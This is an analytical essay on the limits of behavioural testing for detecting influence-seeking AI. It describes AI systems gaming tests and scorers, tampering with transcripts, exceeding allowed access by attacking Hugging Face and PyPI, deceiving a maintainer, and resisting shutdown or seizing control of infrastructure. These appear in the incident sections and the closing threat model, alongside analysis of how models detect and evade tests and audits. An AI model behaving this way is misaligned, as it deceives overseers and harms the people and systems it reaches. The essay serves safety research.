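Telling a chatbot both sides of a quarrel can expose flattery, but it won't expose a system that seeks influence by giving sound answers, because an honest system would give the same answers. Observation can't tell two kinds of system apart if they would act the same way in every situation that anyone observes.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version. Let $\theta$ be a complete hypothesis about how a system behaves, including in situations nobody has tested. Let $P_\theta(D)$ be the probability of getting test results $D$ if that hypothesis is true. The tests can't separate $\theta$ from a rival hypothesis $\theta'$ if

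$$P_{\theta}(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)\quad\text{for every possible } D$$

The two hypotheses may still make different predictions about everything outside the tests. Santos-Grueiro shows that, under certain assumptions, any finite set of tests has this problem if systems can respond to signs that a test is under way. Passing then shows only that a system behaves well under such tests.

To prove that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled a test. It complied less reliably when the prompt only implied one. Because Santos-Grueiro built the model deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one like it. Santos-Grueiro also stresses that tests remain useful for finding failures in the conditions they cover.

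### What a passed check is worth

A good result should reassure us only to the extent that honest systems would produce it more often than influence-seekers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expresses this in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{seeker}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{seeker})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{seeker})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{honest})}$$

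Suppose a developer has 10,000 candidate systems, and 2% of them seek influence. Honest systems pass a check 95% of the time, and influence-seekers pass it 99% of the time. Then 9,310 honest systems and 198 influence-seekers pass, so influence-seekers make up 2.1% of those left. After ten independent checks of this kind, they make up 3.0%. The checks have removed nearly 4,000 systems, only 19 of them influence-seekers, and have slightly raised the chance that any remaining system seeks influence.

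Influence-seeking systems might well pass review more often than honest ones, because they have an extra reason to work out what the reviewer wants. An honest system may fail because it is clumsy, or because it tells a reviewer that their plan is bad.

A check that influence-seekers often fail is far more useful. If they passed only half the time, one check would cut their share from 2% to 1.1%, and ten would cut it to about 0.003%. The second figure assumes that the ten checks are independent. A system that has learned what one reviewer looks for will probably pass the other nine checks too if they test for the same thing.

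*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that gives a coding assistant 1,000 tests before using it for 10,000 tasks. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it aims to write insecure code once it is in use. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at random in 1% of tasks, 1,000 tests with no insecure code would lower the chance that the assistant is misaligned to below 1 in 20,000. The council official who stopped checking after 39 sound recommendations reasoned in much the same way.

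But if the assistant can recognise the tests and misbehaves only afterwards, the odds are still 50:50 after the thousandth test. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode, so accurate laboratory results were useless as a guide to emissions on the road. Kovařík and colleagues also mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and rejected them after an update that took effect months later. People designed both deceptions, but the testers would have had the same problem if the machines had developed the behaviour on their own.

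### Selecting systems that seem nice

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano warns that rewarding systems for seeming nice encourages them to pretend, and this applies to the example here. Using the check changes how influence-seekers behave, or which ones survive, so their pass rate rises from 50% towards 99%.

Suppose 190 of the developer's 200 influence-seekers are blunt and pass each check half the time, while ten are polished and pass 99% of the time. Ten checks remove almost all the blunt ones and leave about nine polished ones. Influence-seekers then make up roughly 0.16% of the remaining systems, down from 2%. Christiano's warning therefore seems too pessimistic about the first few checks, which remove systems that are bad at seeming nice.

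After ten checks, another would do no good, because the surviving influence-seekers pass about 98% of the time. The developer may remember how many systems the early checks caught and trust an eleventh far too much.

If the developer builds new systems by copying the ones that pass review, those that are good at seeming harmless will spread. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of weeds that have evolved to look like the crops they grow among. Farmers pulled up the plants they recognised as weeds, so the ones that resembled the crop left more seed. Weeds take many generations to adapt this way, but a system that can plan could adapt much faster by working out what the reviewers are looking for. For this reason, Christiano thought that careless testing for niceness could make matters worse.

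### Knowing something the system doesn't

Christiano compared efforts to suppress influence-seeking to immune systems. He wrote that these efforts depend on "some kind of epistemic advantage". The people or programs doing the suppressing must know or understand something that the influence-seeker doesn't. Without this advantage, a capable influence-seeker could recognise every check, work out what an honest system would do, and do the same, so it would pass at least as often as an honest system.

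The advantage doesn't have to be superior intelligence. A tax inspector may understand less about tax than the accountants she audits, but she knows which returns she is going to audit and they don't. Suppose that the misaligned coding assistant can't tell tests from real tasks, and wants to get as much insecure code as possible into real use. If it writes insecure code with probability $p$ in each task, it passes all 1,000 tests with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. The average amount of insecure code it gets into use is

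$$10{,}000\,p\,(1-p)^{1000}$$

This is largest when $p$ is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and a clean run lowers the probability that it is misaligned from 50% to about 27%, which is much less reassuring than 1 in 20,000. But the assistant also has to hold back in real use, so it writes about ten pieces of insecure code there instead of the 10,000 it could have written if it recognised the tests. Ten may still be too many if one of them lets thieves into a bank's payment system.

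It can be hard to keep tests ahead of what they are meant to catch. Antivirus companies set up decoy computers to attract viruses, virus writers respond with viruses designed to recognise the decoys, and the companies then build better decoys. Christiano expected people to fall behind in a similar contest with AI systems once the systems became more sophisticated than people. People would then have to automate the checking, and if they used machine learning, training might produce checkers that also seek influence.

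Automated checking can still work even if the checker is less capable than the system it checks, provided it has advantages such as a complete record of the system's work and plenty of time to study it. But its approval is worthless if the two systems share an aim and the checker approves the other's work regardless of what it finds.

### Advisers who can afford to wait

Economists have studied a similar problem with human advisers. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can demonstrate reliability only through actions, and becomes credible by consistently giving accurate, valuable information or performing useful services. These are close to two of the channels Christiano named.

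In models of this kind, a loyal adviser always tells the truth. A disloyal one may tell the truth while the stakes are small so that the client will believe a lie when the stakes are large. Suppose a lie would gain the disloyal adviser 1 in the first of two rounds or 10 in the second, and the client never again believes an adviser who has lied. If the adviser values a second-round gain at 0.9 of the same gain in the first round, lying in the first round is worth 1 and waiting is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. The disloyal adviser therefore tells the truth in the first round, just as a loyal one would.

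With more rounds, a disloyal adviser does better by waiting another round whenever the gain from lying will grow by more than about 11%, since $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$. A client who responds to success by giving an adviser bigger and bigger decisions therefore gives a disloyal adviser a reason to keep behaving well.

The two-round example assumes that the client will follow the adviser in the second round, and the result changes if the client is warier. Suppose 20% of advisers are disloyal, and the client will follow advice on the large decision only if the chance of disloyalty is 10% or less. If every disloyal adviser told the truth in the first round, the chance would still be 20% and the client would refuse the second recommendation. Disloyal advisers would then gain nothing by waiting to lie, so they would do better to lie at once. But if they all lied in the first round, telling the truth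 would prove an adviser loyal, and any one disloyal adviser would gain by waiting.

The two sides reach a balance when five in nine disloyal advisers lie early and the client follows one in nine of the later recommendations. A truthful first round then halves the chance that the adviser is disloyal, from 20% to 10%. It is evidence of loyalty only because the client was hard to convince. A client who would have followed the adviser anyway gives disloyal advisers no reason to lie early, so that client learns nothing from early honesty.

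In the two-round example, one lie ends the adviser's credibility. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is sometimes wrong. They found that an opportunist can then manipulate people repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", because a lie can look like an honest mistake.

Suppose an honest adviser's yes-or-no forecasts are right 80% of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but one time in ten reports the opposite of what it believes, so it is right 74% of the time. If 2% of advisers are opportunists, one wrong forecast should raise the client's estimate that the adviser is an opportunist only from 2% to 2.6%. The client would typically need around 370 forecasts from an opportunist to reach 50%. An AI adviser that lied only about the few questions that mattered most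 to it would be even harder to catch.

Unlike these models, *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) doesn't assume that a loyal adviser will be honest. Its loyal adviser wants what the client wants, but also wants the client to keep listening. Suppose a loyal AI adviser concludes that a ministry should automate one of its offices. An influence-seeking adviser would recommend automation whether or not it was a good idea, so making that recommendation would hurt the loyal adviser's reputation even if automation turned out well. The loyal adviser might therefore recommend against automation to protect its reputation for later decisions. If it cares enough about those later decisions, its advice on this one will contain no information.

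The adviser has good reason to protect its reputation. Suppose the client thinks the adviser is honest with probability $\lambda$, and an honest adviser reads the situation correctly with probability $\gamma$. If automation is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, and a biased adviser always recommends it, the client should believe a recommendation to automate with probability

$$\frac{1-\lambda+\lambda\gamma}{2-\lambda}$$

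If $\gamma$ is 90%, a client who considers an adviser 98% likely to be honest will be 88% confident in the advice. If the client considers the adviser only 50% likely to be honest, that confidence falls to 63%.

Reputation can therefore harm the client as well as help. Morris finds that it makes biased advisers lie less and helps the client learn who is biased, but it also deters honest advisers from giving sincere advice. Any of these effects can outweigh the others. If a developer penalised every answer that looked self-serving, honest systems could withhold advice that was true but looked suspicious, and influence-seeking systems could learn to avoid the same answers.

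Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study a case closer to the bookkeeping assistant, in which the party with hidden motives makes the decisions and relies on someone else for information. A biased decision-maker may act against its own interest for a while to keep getting accurate information. If the two sides' interests might differ a lot, the best arrangement is to start with small stakes and increase them. The greater the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes should be and the faster they should grow.

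The shop owner did something similar by giving the assistant more to do in stages. In the model, this gives biased decision-makers a reason to behave well early on, and some reveal their bias along the way. But in the final round, when the stakes are highest, any that remain always act in their own interest.

### How good the imitation has to be

Many of these models attach little or no penalty to dishonesty itself. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), for example, the opportunist faces none for lying. An AI system might find it harder to imitate an honest one, and with enough checks even a small weakness would show. If influence-seekers passed each check 94% of the time and honest systems 95%, passing all of about 220 independent checks would cut the odds that a system was an influence-seeker to a tenth of their starting value. But an influence-seeking bookkeeper has little to imitate in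 an ordinary month, because it really is keeping accurate books. It has to pretend only when its aim conflicts with the owner's, and it can often pass up those opportunities to act on its own aim. It might also choose misconduct that looks like an honest mistake. Imperfect imitation is therefore a good reason to expect developers to catch mediocre influence-seekers, but a weaker reason to expect them to catch very capable ones.

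Impatience would help more, because developers replace models often and a system that expects to be gone soon has less reason to wait. In the two-round example, the adviser does better by lying at once if its chance of still having the job in the second round is below about 11%. If influence-seekers were common and differed in patience, some would probably act early, while the damage was small. Developers who looked carefully and found no such cases would have some evidence that influence-seekers were rare. This would be weaker evidence about patient systems, including any that didn't mind being replaced because they expected their successors to pursue the same aim.

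A constant pretence would be hard for an AI system to keep up, because millions of people use copies of the same model, while a human adviser has only a few clients. If each of a million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of a revealing slip each day, the chance of at least one slip would be 63% on the first day and more than 99.9% within a week. Because the copies share their weights, one clear betrayal would be evidence about all of them.

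With many copies of an AI in use, there are more chances for one to slip and reveal an aim they share. This matters less if the copies have nothing to hide until some public event, such as a war, gives them all the same opportunity. Users also see only their own conversations, so each might mistake a slip for an ordinary error. And since one exposed lie could lead people to stop using every copy, copies that share an aim have more reason to be careful than a single adviser would.

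The remaining objection is that good conduct is valuable whatever the motive. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant saves the owner $50,000 a year for ten years, then has a 2% chance of betraying him. Ignoring interest, it is worth having unless the betrayal would cost more than $25 million, which is more than most shops could lose. The owner can also make betrayal less attractive by limiting the payments the assistant can make alone. If the assistant gains 1 from each round in which it stays in use, and values each later round at 0.9 of the one before, its future is worth $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$. It will keep behaving as long as no single betrayal is worth more than 9. Sobel gives a related reason why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

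This seems a sufficient answer to the worry for an AI bookkeeper. It is much less convincing for systems that run an army or a power grid, because nobody can put a sensible limit on the possible loss or be sure of surviving it to choose a better system.

### The starting figure

This doesn't show that influence-seekers are common. The 2% in the first example was an assumption, which ten checks raised to 3.0%. If the developer had assumed 0.01%, the same checks would have raised it to 0.015%, and if the developer had assumed 40%, they would have raised it to 50%. Belrose and Pope, who think spontaneous scheming very unlikely, and Christiano, who doesn't, could study the same spotless record and reasonably keep roughly the views they started with, because both views predict that record equally well. Evidence about what training produces could change their minds.

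The spotless record isn't a warning sign either. Passing ten checks multiplied the odds of influence-seeking by only 1.5, because honest systems failed slightly more often than influence-seeking ones. A club that trusts its treasurer after ten honest years also relies on what it knows about people in general, including that most treasurers never steal. Developers have far less experience of what capable AI systems do when they have a real opportunity to take control.

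## Tests for hidden aims, and what present systems do

A developer could learn more from one test than from a year of clean records if an honest system and an influence-seeker would act differently in that test. Such tests are hard to build because the system's suspected aim has to conflict with its task, and the system has to treat the conflict as real. A bad result should also be hard to explain as incompetence.

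Suppose the shop owner tells the bookkeeping assistant that a cheaper program will replace it next month, and asks it to write a handover guide. Gaps in the guide could mean that the assistant left things out to avoid being replaced, or that it writes poor guides. The owner can check by asking a second copy to write the same guide for a new employee who will work alongside it. If only the first guide has gaps, poor writing probably isn't the reason.

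### Changing who benefits

The handover test keeps the task the same and changes what the system stands to gain. Anthropic ran a simple test of this kind on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of that model's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), describes how Claude models rated transcripts on a ten-point scale, to see whether they gave higher ratings when told that Claude had written the transcript. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed measurable favouritism. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points.

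A bias of 0.2 points could still matter if a developer used the ratings to choose between systems. If two systems do equally good work, and the ratings of each vary with a standard deviation of one point, the system favored by 0.2 points would win about 56% of comparisons. But the near-absence of bias is only mildly reassuring about influence-seeking, because a model gains nothing lasting by overrating one transcript, and a patient influence-seeker would have no reason to do it.

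A tougher test would vary the beneficiary and the stakes together. Suppose an AI adviser has to choose between two equally good software contracts. One of them would extend the use of an existing product, which is the adviser itself in half of the cases and an unrelated program in the other half. The contracts are worth either £10,000 or £100 million. If $r$ is the share of cases in which the adviser picks the existing product, the researchers calculate

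$$\Delta = (r_{\text{large, self}} - r_{\text{large, other}}) - (r_{\text{small, self}} - r_{\text{small, other}})$$

An adviser with an ordinary bias towards its own brand would favour it about equally for small and large contracts, so $\Delta$ would be close to zero. An adviser that was fair about small contracts to earn trust for large ones would have a positive $\Delta$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $\Delta$ of 10 percentage points at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 800 answers in each of the four groups, which are easy to collect from an AI system.

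Nobody will risk £100 million on a test, so the large contracts have to be fictional. If the adviser treats them as real only one time in ten, and behaves well otherwise, the average $\Delta$ drops to one point, and the researchers would need about 80,000 answers per group.

### Planting an aim and looking for it

A comparison like this works only if the researchers already suspect a particular aim, but an audit can start without a specific suspicion. In such an audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues published early work on auditing models for hidden objectives in March 2025, and later researchers have reused several of their techniques.

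*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the largest set of such models so far. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Several of these behaviours would help a system gain influence, including flattering users, bonding with them emotionally, promoting itself and opposing AI regulation. Others are secret loyalties.

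The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. At first the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. Half of the models were only shown evasive answers to copy, and the other half were also penalised for confessing.

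The auditor was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each tool.

| Auditor's extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many fragments of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
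| Many forced openings to the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a helper model to write large batches of prompts. They also took the target model out of its usual role or wrote part of its response for it. A model trained to conceal information when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when continuing raw text.

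The auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Auditors using the text-continuation tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the document-trained models, whichever concealment training they had received. The tool helped only modestly on the conversation-trained models, and hardly at all after the tougher concealment training. An aim that arose by accident in training would probably be closer to these harder cases, since nobody would have trained the model on thousands of documents describing it.

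Different tools also found different things, so a developer who relied on a single method would have missed a good deal. With Petri's results, the auditor identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits with the results, compared with 60 without them.

These rates come from a task that was easier than a real audit in one respect, because every model had something to find. In a real audit most models may have no hidden aim, and all ten guesses about such a model would be false leads that somebody has to check. The models also hadn't worked out for themselves that they should hide anything. But Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes had good evidence and failed to turn it into a guess, so a better auditor could do better with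 the same tools.

### Reading the internals

A neural network represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to particular ideas. If researchers could recognise the pattern for "this will get me more control", they might detect an aim before it affected any answer.

AuditBench included five tools that use a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, breaks activations down into features that people can label. An activation oracle is a model that describes another model's activations in words. Steering adds a pattern to the activations to see how the answers change. On average, the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models with the milder concealment training. For conversation-trained models, the rate stayed at about 34%. Activation oracles were among the most useful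 tools, while sparse autoencoders helped very little with any model.

Researchers ran several of these tools on activations from just 50 general questions. An aim that mattered only when someone offered the system control of a budget might not have been active during any of them. The choice of questions therefore partly explains the poor results.

Internal evidence has been more useful for the narrower question of whether a model that broke the rules did so by mistake. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internals indicates that it recognises these actions as transgressive while taking them. This reflects badly on the model's restraint, but it doesn't reveal an aim of the model's own, because the model may only be trying to complete the user's task.

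Detecting that a model seeks influence would be harder than detecting that it knows it is doing something wrong. The concept of influence is presumably active in any honest assistant that summarises an election, so researchers would need to distinguish thinking about influence from wanting it. They could practise on models deliberately trained to want influence, though an aim that arose naturally might look different inside the network.

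### Models that notice the test

The comparison test took a hundred times as many resources when the adviser usually recognised that it was being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. An implausible company name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave may give the test away.

Evaluation awareness appears to be growing. *Section 4a*, a companion to the summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that it was about 30% higher in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's main behavioural audit, which ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios. In a later system card, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5 voices such awareness significantly more often than earlier models did. Mythos 5 also shows it at significant rates but doesn't always put it into words, so counting the times a model says "this looks like a test" underestimates it.

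How much damage this does depends on how close to complete the awareness is. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, the chance that $n$ tests catch it at least once is

$$1-\bigl(1-0.01\,(1-a)\bigr)^{n}$$

With 1,000 tests, the chance is above 99% even if the model recognises half of them. It falls to 63% if the model recognises 90%, and to under 10% if it recognises 99%. A large testing programme therefore remains mostly effective after a moderate rise in awareness, at least for misconduct this common. An influence-seeker that intended to misbehave only once, in circumstances that no test reproduced, would pass even if it never suspected it was being tested.

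In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August report of the same name, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related objection. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more when the model is dangerous. He seems right, because an honest model that notices a test has no reason to change what it does. Average awareness across all models therefore understates the problem with the few dangerous ones.

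Believing that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which a misconfiguration in another company's test environment let Anthropic's models reach the open internet during cybersecurity tests. The models gained access to real computer systems. In one incident, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to plant a harmful package on PyPI, the online library that supplies most software written in Python. It wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation.

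If that belief explained the attack, removing it should have stopped the attack. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and ran it again. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic also noted that the original environment had contained clear evidence that it was real, and that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. Evaluators can use what a model writes about its own beliefs as evidence, but they need other evidence too.

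### System cards and risk reports

Most of what outsiders know about the aims of current models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties. The Sonnet 5 card reports that in the company's own tests, sycophancy, the measure closest to Christiano's third channel, improved markedly over Sonnet 4.6, while answers that discourage or moralise became slightly more common.

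Anthropic's overall risk ratings have nonetheless risen. It rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company then used its August report to raise its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

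The reports consider something like Christiano's advice channel. In February, Anthropic listed "decision sabotage within major governments" as one of eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, and its August report includes a similar item. Much of the August report's argument that the risks are low relies on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In tests, they are bad at reasoning without leaving traces, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. As Mowshowitz notes, the report concedes that many of its other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities did.

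This argument works better against sabotage than against the early stage of Christiano's story. An adviser that gave sound recommendations so that ministers would consult it more would only have to hide its reasons. If current models can't keep such reasons out of their written reasoning, developers could search it for mentions of being kept in use or consulted more, and finding none would be somewhat reassuring. It would be less reassuring if the system's helpful habits had spread through selection, because then there would be no reasons to find.

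Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice misconduct. He points out that one evaluation gave models unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that the company discovered this only in a retrospective review after the trouble at OpenAI.

Staged scenarios have produced more sinister conduct than the cards report from ordinary use. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened later. The mislabelling is the most relevant here because a model that labels data for other systems has some influence over how they turn out. But the agents in that case already had the job they abused, and hadn't done months of good work to get it.

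### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI agents taking power that nobody gave them began on 8 July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Because of a mistake, perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs couldn't be broken into that way.

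METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Agents that were supposed to be isolated discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

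Within hours the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got a flag improperly, so they looked for ways to make a forged success look genuine. They broke into Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their forged flags on the first evening.

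METR inferred the agents' motive largely from their written reasoning, which can mislead, as the PyPI case shows. But here the agents' behavior supports METR's inference, because they already had the answers and would have gained very little by stealing answers.

This was influence-seeking in the broad sense, because the agents took control of other people's computers to get a passing score. One of them even gained authority by organising useful work. It handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of those assignments. But the attack was neither patient nor innocuous, and it was a very poor way to gain lasting influence. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI afterwards deactivated, encrypted and put out of its own researchers' reach.

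Two findings are harder to dismiss. Some agents ruined their own chances of success on a task to run experiments that helped the rest, occasionally after another agent had pressed them to. Copies that shared an aim might behave this way, although one OpenAI researcher offered a more mundane explanation, that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. At least a fifth of the agents also showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% managed it in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and never mentioned fooling people, but a system that can fool a scorer is some way towards being able to fool people.

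METR acknowledges weaknesses in its inquiry. The transcripts were so long that METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. This model had itself taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. The inquiry didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse given the chance.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

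Later the same month, agents in a British government test tried to win a real person's trust. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the models' safety filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Two of these came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, so nine of its 43 runs must have included at least one unauthorised action.

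In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

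Open-source software is a good place to look for Christiano's early stage, because contributors earn authority there by being useful. Someone who fixes bugs reliably for two years may gain the right to approve other people's changes. A patient influence-seeker would have kept one identity, made real repairs and added no malicious code until much later. The Mythos 5 agent, by contrast, had a few days to solve a challenge, so it forged a reputation.

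AISI concluded that the agent did all this to complete its task. Some of the prompts contained an error that made the challenge look impossible by permitted means, which may have encouraged the agent to overstep. The error can't be the full explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

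One agent did do something that resembles accumulating resources. It left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. The accounts outlasted the first agent's run, but they were used for the same challenge, and nobody has reported that the agents kept anything for another purpose.

### No patient case so far

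There appears to be no publicly recorded case of an AI system patiently gaining influence through good service to use it for its own aims. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. In all the cases examined here, the systems overreached while trying to finish a task quickly.

The absence of patient cases from incident reports is very weak evidence that they don't happen. AISI's inquiry began because a security monitor flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Routine useful work, such as balancing the books, doesn't trigger such a flag. Researchers may not have been looking for patient cases either. According to an unofficial, unverified summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR's assessment of agents inside four AI companies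 excluded "indirect undermining of human control", the category that would most naturally cover this kind of conduct.

A clean audit is stronger evidence, and AuditBench gives a rough idea of how strong. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. If the audit would find such an aim 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If the audit relies on ordinary chat, which has a 35.5% success rate, a clean result lowers the chance only to 6.7%. Both reductions would be smaller if the model hid its aim more skilfully than the planted aims were hidden.

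The incidents offer some reassurance about the models involved. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, more than 90% joined in, and they wrote down what they were doing and why. If that model had a patient plan to gain people's trust, we would expect at least some copies to see that the attack would ruin it. Their recklessness suggests that they had no such plan or were very bad at keeping to it.

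This evidence may become scarcer, because developers are trying to train models to be less reckless, with some success. *Section 4a* reports that Mythos Preview cheated on computer-use tasks 3.8% of the time when instructed not to, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6. If incidents become rarer over the next few years, models may have stopped overreaching, or they may have learned when overreaching gets them caught. Developers would have a better chance of telling which if they kept some tests out of training and didn't use the results to decide what to train next.

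## When large influence would turn into loss of human control

An influence-seeking system might behave well for years, or even indefinitely. Christiano expected it to stop only when behaving well was no longer its best way to keep or gain influence.

Imagine a system that runs a country's power grid and could refuse to hand it back. The attempt would succeed with probability $p$. To the system, success is worth $V$, failure is worth $L$, and carrying on as before is worth $C$. If it judges its options by their average result, it breaks with the people it works for when

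$$pV + (1-p)L > C$$

The cases below use $V = 100$ and $L = 0$, so a failed attempt leaves the system with nothing.

| Chance of success ($p$) | Value of carrying on ($C$) | Average value of breaking | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 1 | Carries on |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | Breaks |
| 0.5 | 60 | 50 | Carries on |

An attempt to take control from humans with a 1% chance of success isn't worth making, even for a system that gets very little from behaving well. If the chance is 50%, whether the attempt is worth making depends on how much the system already has to lose.

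A system that people are about to switch off has almost nothing to lose. If $C$ falls to 0.5, even a 1% chance is worth taking. This fits one of the early failures Christiano expected, in which a law-enforcement system starts seizing resources and defending itself when people detect its bad behaviour and try to decommission it.

A cautious system would wait for better odds before trying to break from human control. If it valued influence by its square root, carrying on with 30 units would be worth about 5.5 to it. An even chance of ending up with 100 units or none would be worth only 5, so it would carry on. A less cautious system that valued influence in proportion to its amount would try to break away, because the same chance would be worth 50 to it and carrying on only 30.

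Waiting can also be valuable. If the chance of success will rise from 50% to 80% next year, and the system values next year's gains at 90% of this year's, waiting is worth 72 and breaking now is worth 50. $C$ therefore has to include the option of breaking later. A powerful system that hasn't broken yet may be waiting for a better chance.

### A failure people couldn't recover from

Christiano thought the incentives would change once people could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail at about the same time. In *What failure looks like*, a shock pushes a few systems into conditions unlike those in their training, and they fail. Their failure worsens the shock, so more systems face unfamiliar conditions and fail too. Meanwhile, frightened people make mistakes.

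How far a failure spreads depends on how closely the systems are connected. If each failing system brings down $r$ others on average, one failure leads to about $1/(1-r)$ failures in total. That is two failures when $r$ is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Once $r$ reaches 1, a single failure can spread through the whole network.

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main system. Dung and Mai make this point about AI safety techniques, which developers increasingly combine in the hope that some will work when others fail. If a hospital's main and reserve systems run on the same model, a flaw in that model could make both fail at once.

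A failure on this scale could leave people less able to stop a break by an influence-seeking system, which would raise $p$. The customers who rewarded the system's good conduct might also be gone, which would lower $C$. If $p$ rose from 0.2 to 0.5 while $C$ fell from 40 to 20, a system that had been far from breaking would now have a strong reason to break.

Christiano expected people to lose control during a crisis, because they would first become unable to recover when they were already weakened. Suppose a country needs 6,000 engineers to run its grid by hand, and has 10,000 now but loses 500 a year to retirement. It would fall to 6,000 after eight years in peacetime, but after only four if a war also took 2,000 engineers.

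Christiano's catastrophe can look much like an ordinary disaster while it is happening. Engineers restart the grid after an ordinary disaster and life goes on, but after Christiano's catastrophe, powerful influence-seeking systems would still be there, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. He thought making society less dependent on such machines would take a large and perhaps very expensive effort.

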